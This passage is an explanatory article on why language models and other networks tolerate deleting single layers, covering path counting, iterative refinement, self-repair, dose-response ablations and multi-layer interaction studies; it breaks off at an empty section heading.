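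Looped models run the same layers several times, so a layer's weights aren't tied to a single depth. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four looped models and found that each pass through the loop tended to repeat a sequence of stages like the one in a comparable ordinary model. In Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with no separate closing layers, the late layers of each pass bring the stream closer to a next-token prediction. In later passes, the early layers first turn it back into a less word-like form. The late layers therefore act like last layers even when another whole pass follows.

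Some looped models have extra layers that run once after the loop, and these closing layers can take over the final stage. Blayney and colleagues studied retrofitted models, their term for looped models that began as ordinary language models. In these, the loop repeats the middle stages, while separate opening and closing layers handle the first and last. This supports the view that different layers do different jobs. However, Blayney and colleagues tracked attention patterns and what they could read from the residual stream, and did not measure how deleting a layer affects the model.

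Lad and colleagues' results from repeating blocks are also evidence against position as the explanation. Repeating a block at 80% to 90% of the depth changes the residual stream when few layers remain to correct it, yet the scores improved.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the damage from deleting a last layer comes from losing its function and how much from the lack of later repair. Even if a layer turns the stream sharply and contains many suppression neurons, most of the damage from deleting it could be due to its being last. To compare layers fairly, an experimenter would have to measure the damage immediately after each deletion, before any later layer runs. That requires a separate read-out for every depth, because the model's own read-out fits only the final state. Balef and colleagues trained such read-outs for the tabular models. Similar read-outs for the Thinker would show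 whether deleting L47 does more immediate damage than deleting L30, or whether the damage simply goes unrepaired.

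## Why can a network lose almost any interior layer?

If later layers offset the damage from a deletion, as Fan and colleagues believe they do in the Thinker, an ablation map understates the importance of every layer that has others after it. But there are at least two other possible reasons why accuracy barely changes. A residual network contains many routes from input to output, and enough of them may remain without one layer. Or each interior layer may make such a small correction that removing one hardly matters. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they differ on what the deleted layer did and how the rest of the network behaves without it.

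### Many paths from input to output

Veit and colleagues proposed the path explanation for their image classifiers. It comes from writing out what a residual network adds up. Take three layers, and call the stream that enters the first one x. Each layer computes its addition from everything before it, so the final stream is:

x + g_1(x) + g_2(x + g_1(x)) + g_3(x + g_1(x) + g_2(x + g_1(x)))

Information can go through each layer or around it, so three layers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and n layers give 2^n. Deleting layer 2 removes every path that goes through it.

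| Layers on the path | After deleting layer 2 |
|---|---|
| None | Open |
| 1 | Open |
| 2 | Closed |
| 3 | Open |
| 1 and 2 | Closed |
| 1 and 3 | Open |
| 2 and 3 | Closed |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Closed |

Half of the paths remain. VGG has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

Removing a layer eliminates half of the paths but can reduce the output by much less than half, because the paths don't all contribute equally. Suppose each of three layers multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to the stream. Starting from 1, the path around every layer contributes 1, each one-layer path 0.1, each two-layer path 0.01, and the three-layer path 0.001, for a total of 1.331. Without layer 2, the total is 1.21, about 9% less. Real layers are not linear, so the eight paths count the routes through a real network but don't correspond to separate terms that add up to its output.

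Most paths go through about half of the blocks, because there are far more ways to choose half than to choose only a few or nearly all. In Veit and colleagues' network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. To find which path lengths matter in training, they measured the gradient, the signal that training sends back from the output to adjust the weights. They picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient back through those blocks and around the others, and recorded how much of it reached the input. They did this 1,000 times for each k.

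The gradient through a path shrank exponentially with the path's length. Veit and colleagues multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept the paths short. It misclassified 5.96% of the images, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

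Short paths are also more likely to survive a deletion. If a researcher deletes d of n blocks, the share of paths through k blocks that stay open is C(n − d, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a single deletion this simplifies to 1 − k/n. With 54 blocks, the formula gives:

| Blocks on the path | Open after one deletion | Open after ten deletions |
|---|---|---|
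| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

One deletion therefore removes between 9% and 31% of the paths that carry most of the gradient, which helps explain why it does so little harm. The last column fits this explanation less well. With ten blocks deleted, the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly, although only 8% of the 11-block paths remained. About one in a thousand of all its paths remained (Veit and colleagues write one in a million, but 2^44 is 1/1,024 of 2^54). Either a small fraction of the paths is enough, or accuracy depends on something other than their number.

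Counting paths also can't explain why deleting some layers does more damage than deleting others. Deleting the first layer removes exactly as many paths as deleting any other layer, and the same share of the paths of each length. The first layer of a text model is critical only if nearly all the useful paths go through it, and the path count gives no reason to expect that.

This account explains why networks tolerate deletions without special training. Veit and colleagues trained another network with stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training. That network tolerated deletions only slightly better than the ordinary one, and the gain seemed to be limited to the downsampling blocks.

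### Small corrections in a shared format

Another explanation, often called iterative inference, is that each interior layer receives a draft of the prediction and improves it a little. This process still works after a layer is removed only if the next layer can use the draft without the missing improvement, so the interior layers must all read and write the stream in roughly the same format.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compare a network's layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas and passes it on. They tested the idea on two text models, Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They left the opening and closing layers alone and changed how the middle layers ran, without retraining Llama2-7B. They scored Llama2-7B by its median result across several benchmarks, on a scale from 0 for guessing to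 1 for the intact model. The table lists the changes from most to least harmful.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Falls quickly to the level of guessing |
| Skip them | Falls gradually as more are skipped |
| Run them in parallel on the same input and average the results | Falls less than with skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Falls less than in parallel |
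| Run them in random order | Falls less than in reverse |
| Run them in parallel, three times over | Falls least |

Running the layers in the wrong order did less harm than skipping them, and Lad and colleagues found the same when they swapped neighbouring layers. A format shared by the layers would explain this, but path counting does not, because reordering creates paths that the network never used in training.

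The layers do not all seem to share the same format. In Llama2-13B, Sun and colleagues compared the direction of the residual stream at different depths and found separate groups for layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one or two. This comparison alone is weak evidence, since neighbouring states will look alike whenever a layer adds little. But it agrees with the deletion results, and with the idea that the first layer converts its input into a form the later layers can use.

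The result for the parallel layers needs some arithmetic. Each layer's output is the stream it received plus its own addition, so averaging M layers that all received h gives:

h + (1/M) × (g_1(h) + g_2(h) + ... + g_M(h))

Ten layers run in parallel thus add only a tenth of the sum of their individual updates. Sun and colleagues suggest that repeating the parallel step helps because some layers contribute only after others have done their part, just as a painter who adds wheels must first see a car. A simpler explanation may be that the layers need ten passes to add their usual total. This would predict Sun and colleagues' finding that the best number of passes grows roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

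Some tasks do seem to need the layers in a fixed order. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, fell the most under several of the changes. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up the right calculation for the price of some clothes but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. Arithmetic is therefore poorly described as a set of small corrections that can happen in any order. Pythia-6.9B tolerated the changes less well than Llama2-7B, especially changes in order, but tolerance does not seem to fall as models get larger. When Sun and colleagues skipped the same share of middle layers in Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, performance fell in much the same way.

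Because the copies failed, Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a format but perform different functions. The copies pushed the stream steadily away from its usual directions, so the later layers received unfamiliar input.

A layer can learn to do the work of several if it is trained to run repeatedly, which the centre layer of Llama2-7B was not. Balef and colleagues trained three versions of a small tabular model: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one with a single layer that runs six times. The looped version performed almost identically to the six-layer version with a fifth of the parameters, while the version that ran its layer only once was clearly worse. In that model, depth seems useful mainly because it allows repeated passes.

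### What the effect of depth on the loss suggests

If interior layers make small corrections, adding more of them should improve a model gradually. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, estimated by how much. They used about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of text models trained at many sizes, and split the loss into parts that depend on width (the number of values in the stream), depth and the amount of training data:

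loss = A / width^0.98 + B / depth^1.2 + C / data^0.30 + a constant

The exponent for depth is 1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with 1. If it is 1, the depth part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

Liu and colleagues then asked which use of depth would produce this pattern. One candidate is strict refinement, where each layer takes the next step along a smooth path from input to answer. With ℓ layers, the error in each step is proportional to 1/ℓ^2. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is √ℓ times the error in one step, which is proportional to 1/ℓ^1.5. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss should fall as 1/ℓ^3.

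The other candidate is averaging, in which each of the ℓ layers makes its own noisy attempt at the same overall change and supplies 1/ℓ of the result. Each layer's error is then proportional to 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, their total is √ℓ times as large, or proportional to 1/√ℓ. The loss scales with the square of that total, so it falls as 1/ℓ, which is much closer to the estimate from Chinchilla.

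They checked both predictions in small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers, trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When all the layers of the larger network had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent rose towards 3 during training. It stayed near 1 when the layers had unrelated weights. But networks imitating a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 if their training was incomplete, so an exponent near 1 doesn't by itself show that the path isn't smooth.

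Measurements inside language models also favour the averaging explanation. In Pythia 410M, most middle layers rotate the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and the angles are smaller in deeper Pythia models. But the updates that successive layers add to the stream point in nearly unrelated directions. If the layers followed a smooth path, each update would resemble the one before.

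If refinement works by averaging, each layer would mainly add another estimate whose errors partly cancel those of earlier layers, rather than correct its predecessor's mistakes. Deleting one of 48 layers would then remove only one of 48 estimates, which is close to Veit and colleagues' idea of a network as an ensemble. Averaging could also help explain why copies of one layer do so badly. If each copy makes roughly the same error, ten copies add up to ten times that error, while ten independent errors of the same size add up to only about 3.2 times. The failure of the copies therefore doesn't prove that the middle layers have different functions.

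Liu and colleagues say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms. They also allow that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. To illustrate this, they garbled the words "The Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and then restored one internal state at a time in Pythia 12B. An earlier group of layers seemed to gather information about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle". If this is right, a network can have functional stages that deleting one layer at a time wouldn't reveal, because no stage depends on any one of its layers.

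### Repair by later layers

In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that GPT-2 small could still complete many sentences with the right name after researchers removed the attention heads that normally supply it. Other heads, which the paper called backup heads, partly took over their function.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole attention layers. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They tested a 32-layer text model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

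The experiment compared two measures for each attention part and each MLP part. The direct effect is how much the part's own addition raises the logit of the model's top prediction, with everything else held at its normal value. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the addition and lets the later layers respond. The replacements came from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

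Two changes in later layers explained the gap. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 raised the logit more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention part that adds 1 point to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3 points.

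*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They speculate that training occasionally breaks a component by accident and so favours networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

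They also point out that an ablation can have no total effect either because a later component was already cancelling the ablated component's contribution or because a backup replaces it. Suppose a component adds 1 point. If a later component always subtracts whatever the first one added, the result is 0 with or without the first component. If instead a backup adds 1 point only when the first component fails, the result is 1 either way.

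In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

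Some of this repair requires no response from any later component, only the rescaling of the stream before the read-out (renormalisation). Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If r is the stream's length before the ablation divided by its length afterwards, and the replacement itself adds nothing to the right token, then:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × direct effect

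If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The drop is 0.19 smaller than the direct effect because the stream is 2% shorter.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that renormalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They call the figure a rough indication because self-repair is too noisy to summarise precisely. Renormalisation is probably relevant to identity skips. When one head in Pythia-160M had its output replaced with zero, the norm of the residual stream fell on all of the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, compared with 91% of them when the output was resampled.

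Renormalisation can't explain why accuracy survives a deletion. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can make a loss in one logit look smaller or change the model's confidence, but it can't change which answer ranks first.

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 point to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of it, but they vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

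They suggest that gradual refinement could produce self-repair as a side effect. If several heads can do the same task, the earliest one may do it and leave a sign in the stream that the task is complete. If that head is removed, the sign is missing, so a later head does the task. When they gave backup heads the stream that the usual name-copying heads receive, the backups began to copy names, which supports this explanation. But they noticed no repair of some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, so the explanation probably covers only some tasks.

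### Following the recovery layer by layer

These studies removed heads, or the attention and MLP parts of layers. Balef and colleagues looked for repair after deleting whole layers of their six tabular models. They skipped one layer, then used read-outs trained for each depth to measure prediction quality after every later layer. Quality should never have dropped if the skipped layer was redundant, but should have dropped and then returned to where it would have been without the skip if later layers repaired the damage.

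Deleting a middle or late layer often made predictions worse at first, but they recovered in later layers, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). In TabPFN(2.5), performance on some tasks dropped a lot right after the skipped layer but was almost unchanged at the end. A model can therefore have a near-normal final score despite a real loss partway through the network. The models did not recover from losing the first layer.

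Gradual refinement can produce this recovery without any backup mechanism in the later layers. If 12 layers each remove half of the remaining error, starting from 100%, the error after layer 4 is normally 6.25%, but 12.5% if layer 4 is missing. By the end it is 0.05% instead of 0.02%, a difference that few tests would detect. Each later layer follows its usual rule, but its correction is twice as large because it has twice as much error to work on. Refinement would also predict recovery from the loss of the first layer, which doesn't happen, so that layer must be doing something other than refinement.

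### Opposition that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from fixed rules of this kind. In their view, later components already counteract a signal in the intact model. Deleting the signal also ends this counteraction, which looks like self-repair.

In a test, four text models with seven to nine billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

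Instead of just removing the core's signal, they varied its strength. At a dose of λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and favours neither verdict. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the right verdict. The measure, E, is how far the right verdict's lead over the wrong one falls when the later neuron's activation is swapped for its value on the partner statement. They found that:

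E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the neuron contributes when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. For one late neuron in Mistral-7B, own is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40, which gives:

| Dose λ | Core signal | Later neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.79 |
| 0.5 | Half strength | −0.59 |
| 0 | Absent | −0.39 |
| −1 | Reversed | About 0 |

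Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40 points because the neuron, which already opposed the right verdict in the intact model, now opposes it half as strongly. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models might mistake this change for a backup switching on. The neuron's response is also proportional to the amount of signal removed, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure would not respond until the signal had become weak enough.

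A direction is a neuron or a similar small unit that always writes the same vector to the stream. The core could influence 81 later directions, and 68 of them followed the law with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope and acted as counterweights. The other 16 had a positive slope and passed the signal on, so removing the core also weakened their support for the right verdict. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions linked to words such as "true" and "false".

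They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range of response, which confirms that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off. The size of the slope was partly predictable from how well the vector written by the core matched what the later direction reads, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation.

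The dose scale shows how arbitrary ordinary ablations can be. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the halfway point is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which more than reverses the signal. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. An identity skip sets all of a layer's thousands of neurons to zero, so it probably combines many different doses.

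Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the later neurons they audited, one in each of three models. In half the cases it would have pushed the change in the opposite direction. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the interventions differ. Swapping an activation for its partner's value needn't shorten the stream, while deleting a component usually does, and Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not apply to deletions. For an identity skip, the 30% is the more relevant figure, although it is rougher and comes from single heads.

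The dose law also provides only limited evidence about layers. It describes how single directions respond to one or two neurons, on one task and at one answer token. Deleting a whole layer may push the stream far outside the range in which the law holds.

Self-repair also may not always be a release of opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As these were removed, the heads that normally suppress the retrieved token almost completely stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. The paper then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed the token less, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. But the backup heads did not respond as they had to the full removal, so their response must depend on a less direct route.

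*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by identifying components whose removal does more damage once the main components are gone. It also shows that measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. A backup that does almost nothing in the intact model has no opposing effect that a deletion could remove. Networks probably compensate in both ways, through dormant backups becoming active and through opposing effects being removed, and we can't tell which occurred just because a deletion did almost no damage.

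### Where the explanations disagree

One way to separate the explanations is to delete a layer while holding every later layer's addition at its normal value, so that only the deleted layer's own addition is missing. Comparing the result with an ordinary deletion shows whether the later layers' response helps or hurts.

If the network is mainly a collection of independent paths, holding the later layers' outputs fixed should leave the damage the same or slightly smaller, because it preserves the paths that run through the deleted layer and then a later one. In the example where each layer multiplied its input by 0.1, deleting layer 2 lowers the output by 0.121 points normally and by 0.110 with layer 3's output held fixed. If later layers repair the damage, holding their outputs fixed should make it worse. McGrath and colleagues ran a test of this kind by comparing direct and total effects,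 and their results favour repair for the attention and MLP parts of their model on factual prompts.

In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer changed the later layers' additions relatively little. This fits the idea that layers make separate contributions better than the idea that later layers repair the damage. The two explanations may therefore apply at different depths or in different models.

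| Explanation | Later layers held fixed | Middle layers in a new order | Layer faded out gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent paths | Same damage or slightly less | No reason to expect tolerance | No compensating change in later layers |
| Averaging in a shared format | About the same damage | Little damage | No compensating change in later layers |
| Successive correction | More damage | Little damage if the corrections are independent | Later corrections grow steadily |
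| Backup that switches on | More damage | No clear prediction | Compensation begins only below some level |
| Standing opposition | More damage | No clear prediction | Opposition weakens steadily from the start |

The last column describes an experiment that would extend the dose law to whole layers. The experimenter would multiply a layer's addition by a factor that falls gradually from 1 to 0, with 0 equivalent to an identity skip, and record at each step what every later layer adds to the right answer. Steady correction and standing opposition would both give a smooth response, but the intact network would distinguish them, because a correcting layer already supports the right answer there while an opposing layer works against it.

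Neither experiment requires retraining, so Fan and colleagues could test their claim of compensation in the Thinker. For each interior layer, they would measure the right option's lead over the others in three runs of the same clip: intact, with the layer bypassed, and with the layer bypassed while later layers' additions are held fixed. If the lead fell much further in the third run than in the second, later layers would be compensating. If it barely fell in either, the layer's own addition would have mattered little to that answer.

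## Does a harmless deletion mean that the work is spread out?

In the Thinker, no single deletion stopped the answer from surfacing, and Fan and colleagues conclude that retrieval is distributed across the interior layers. But they deleted only one layer at a time, and a network can withstand that for different reasons. The interior layers may do nothing for the task. Several may be able to do the same job, so the network can spare any one. Or each may do a small part of the job, so losing one barely matters. Distinguishing these cases requires deleting several layers at once.

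### Three networks with the same map

Imagine three networks with 30 interior layers each. All of them score the right answer to a question 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong one.

- In the idle network, the interior layers add nothing to this lead. Other layers supply all of it.
- In the backup network, interior layers A, B and C can each supply 6 points. The first one to run does so, and the others add nothing unless the points are missing. Without all three, the right answer would be 1 point behind.
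- In the shared network, each of the 30 interior layers adds 0.2 points. Without them, the right answer would again be 1 point behind.

The table shows how many points of the lead each deletion removes. The interaction is the number of points the joint deletion removes minus the sum of the points the single deletions remove.

| Layers deleted | Idle | Backup | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
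| Any two of them | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Interaction of A, B and C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All 30 interior layers | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The single deletions look almost the same in all three networks. Deleting layers in pairs wouldn't reveal the backups either, because a third layer could still perform the function. The interaction identifies the backup network once all three layers are deleted, but it is zero in the other two networks. An experimenter has to delete enough layers for the small shares to add up to tell those two apart.

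The interaction is only informative on a continuous score such as the lead, because accuracy would blur the distinction. The shared network has no backups, but its accuracy also stays flat and then collapses. It still answers correctly with 24 interior layers deleted and gets the answer wrong with 26.

Even continuous scores can create an interaction. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer text model. Removing each layer separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%, but removing all three together raised it by 22.3%. Part of the excess is arithmetic. Independent additions to the loss multiply perplexity, so they would give 1.051 × 1.065 × 1.054 = 1.180, an increase of 18.0%. The remaining interaction is about 4 percentage points, which puts these layers close to the shared network.

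GPT-2 small has clearer backups, at least among its attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three heads that normally supply the right name in a sentence, and the name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a much larger gap in models that reverse or sort sequences, where removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from their individual results.

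Interactions can also be negative. If layer B only processes what layer A has written, deleting either layer lowers the score by 6 points, and deleting both still lowers it by 6, so the interaction is 6 − 12 = −6. *Accordion* (2026) reports a negative interaction in a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat, while removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. The second passes may depend on one another, though *Accordion* cautions that the discrepancy doesn't identify a mechanism. Adding up the effects of single-layer deletions can therefore overstate the importance of a group of layers as well as understate it.

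### What layers produce only together

A change in the final score depends on both the deleted layers and how later layers respond. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, instead measure the interaction inside the network, as a vector in the residual stream.

Suppose layer i runs before layer j. If both run, layer j adds g_j(h + g_i(h)) to the stream. If the experimenter bypasses layer i, layer j adds g_j(h). The interaction is the difference:

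U_ij = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)

It is zero if layer j adds the same vector either way. The same quantity comes from combining runs with different layers bypassed. Write F_ij for the stream after both layers, F_i for the stream after layer i alone, and F_j for the stream after layer j alone. Then:

U_ij = F_ij - F_i - F_j + h

This form extends to larger groups by inclusion-exclusion, a counting rule that removes overlaps. For three layers:

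U_123 = F_123 - F_12 - F_13 - F_23 + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 - h

Subtracting the three pairs removes everything that two layers can produce together, but it removes each single layer's effect one time too many. The next three terms add those effects back, and the last term subtracts the original stream. This leaves the part that appears only when all three layers run. For k layers, the rule starts with the result for the full group, subtracts the results with one layer missing, adds those with two missing, and so on, which takes 2^k runs.

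The measure shows whether layers interact, but not how. If layer j adds 2 points only when layer i has written a feature, U is 2 − 0 = 2. If layer j is a backup that adds 2 points only when layer i has failed, U is 0 − 2 = −2. Kim and Lim report the length of the vector, which is 2 in both cases. Idle layers and layers that contribute independently both score zero.

To compare networks, they divide this length by the length of what the last layer in the group adds when all the others have run. The table shows this ratio for groups of neighbouring layers in Pythia-6.9B, before training and at the latest checkpoint they used.

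| Layers in the group | Before training | After 134 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 |

The measure grew during training in all seven models tested, at every group size (35 comparisons). In Pythia-1.4B, the growth began only after about two billion tokens. Training therefore makes layers depend more on what neighbouring layers have done, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a trained network is a stack of independent refinements.

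Kim and Lim warn against reading the ratio as a share, and it can exceed 1, so the figure of 1.40 doesn't mean that six-layer cooperation makes up most of the last layer's work. For six layers, U combines 32 versions of the last layer's addition, one for each choice of which earlier layers run. If each version contained an unrelated part one quarter as long as the addition itself, these parts would combine to a length of √32 × 0.25, or 1.41. The same assumption gives 0.50 for three layers, 0.71 for four and 1.00 for five, all close to the measured values. Many modest, unpredictable changes in the last layer's output could therefore account for the rise with group size, without any computation that needs all six layers. The growth over training needs another explanation, because the network started with the same architecture.

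Kim and Lim also tested whether the interaction matters for the output. They subtracted U from the stream straight after the last layer of the group and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length. Removing U did more damage in all 35 cases, but the margin varied widely. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, removing U multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For six layers of the same model the factors were 1,253 and 898, and for four layers of Amber-7B they were 1.1 and 1.04. A random vector is also a weak control, because later layers are more likely to use a direction that an earlier layer writes to than a random one.

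Layers that interact weakly can still be unsafe to remove, because each may contribute a lot on its own. Kim and Lim checked this by removing whole blocks of layers from models including Pythia-6.9B. Belrose and colleagues had found that deleting any one layer after the first barely affected this model. Removing layers 22 to 25 together roughly doubled its perplexity, from 19.3 to 39.7. Removing layers 3 to 6 raised it to 8,146, about 200 times the perplexity from removing layers 22 to 25, even though the two regions look almost equally dispensable one layer at a time.

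### Trying every combination

Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also tested combinations of distant layers. In four text models with 28 to 40 layers, they paired neighbouring layers to keep the number of combinations manageable, then removed every possible set of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model. In the smallest model, they also removed every set of up to three single layers. This produced about 53,000 pruned models, which they scored by their loss on Wikipedia text.

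Each model had between three and five critical groups, usually near the start, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. Removing two critical groups together did much less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. A negative interaction can therefore come from a score that has hit its limit, even if the layers don't depend on one another.

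Among the other groups, the interaction was positive and weakened with distance. Removing two nearby groups together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, while groups more than about ten layers apart hardly interacted. The effect grew as more groups were removed. With six removed, the joint damage differed from the sum of the individual damages by an average of 25% to 50% of the joint damage, depending on the model.

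Su, Xiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the interaction between nearby layers and found only partial support for the obvious one, that the layers back each other up. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls a positive interaction "the signature of redundancy", after finding that removing a whole community of connected attention heads did far more damage than removing its parts separately would suggest.

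They first replaced the removed groups with their average output instead of skipping them. The interaction remained, so the loss of a constant offset can't explain it. They then measured how much of the removed output later layers restored, which is a form of self-repair. The amount restored predicted the size of the interaction poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.17, while distance predicted it well. The remaining candidate explanation was that nearby groups compute similar things. After allowing for distance, similarity helped to predict the interaction in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not reliably in Qwen3-14B and not at all in Gemma-3-4B. Neighbouring layers may well compensate for each other's removal in some models, but a positive interaction alone doesn't prove it.

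### Why a repair changes the ranking

A single-layer map does not show which layers are best to remove together, because nearby layers interact and the damage from removing several is not the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The groups that do the least damage alone tend to be neighbours, and removing the four least damaging gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible choice in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. When four or more groups were removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers, and the best single block was 18% to 588% worse.

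Su, Xiang and colleagues then replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map. They fitted the map on sample text to approximate the run's output from the MLP output of the layer just before it, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Because one map covers a whole run, it can also make up for some of the extra damage from removing neighbouring layers together. With this repair, the best set of layers to remove became one block, or one block and a separate short run.

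The table shows perplexities for the largest removals in each model. The fourth column is for the set that was best without repair, measured after repair. The last column is for the best set found when the search takes the repair into account.

| Model and layers removed | Intact | Best set, no repair | Same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
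| Gemma-3-4B, 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

In Qwen3-14B, repairing the wrong set even made the model worse than leaving it unrepaired.

The best pair of layers to remove can change when linear maps repair the damage. Suppose removing either of two neighbouring layers, P and Q, does 1 point of damage, and removing a distant layer, R, does 1.5. Suppose also that P and Q have an interaction of 2, meaning that removing both does 2 points more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing P and Q then does 4 points of damage, while removing P and R does 2.5, so P and R are the better pair to remove even though R does the most damage on its own. Now suppose a single linear map reduces the damage from losing P and Q to 1.2, while separate maps reduce the damage from losing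 P and R to 1.8. P and Q become the better pair to remove. The layers do the same work in both cases, but with a repair, a layer's importance reflects only what a linear map can't replace, rather than everything the network loses.

The top of the ranking is more stable. Without repair, every best set kept all the critical groups, and Su, Xiang and colleagues excluded those groups from the search with repair. The Thinker's L0 would probably stay critical no matter which other layers were missing. Its interior layers have no fixed order, because the damage from deleting one depends on which others remain.

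### Removing half of a network

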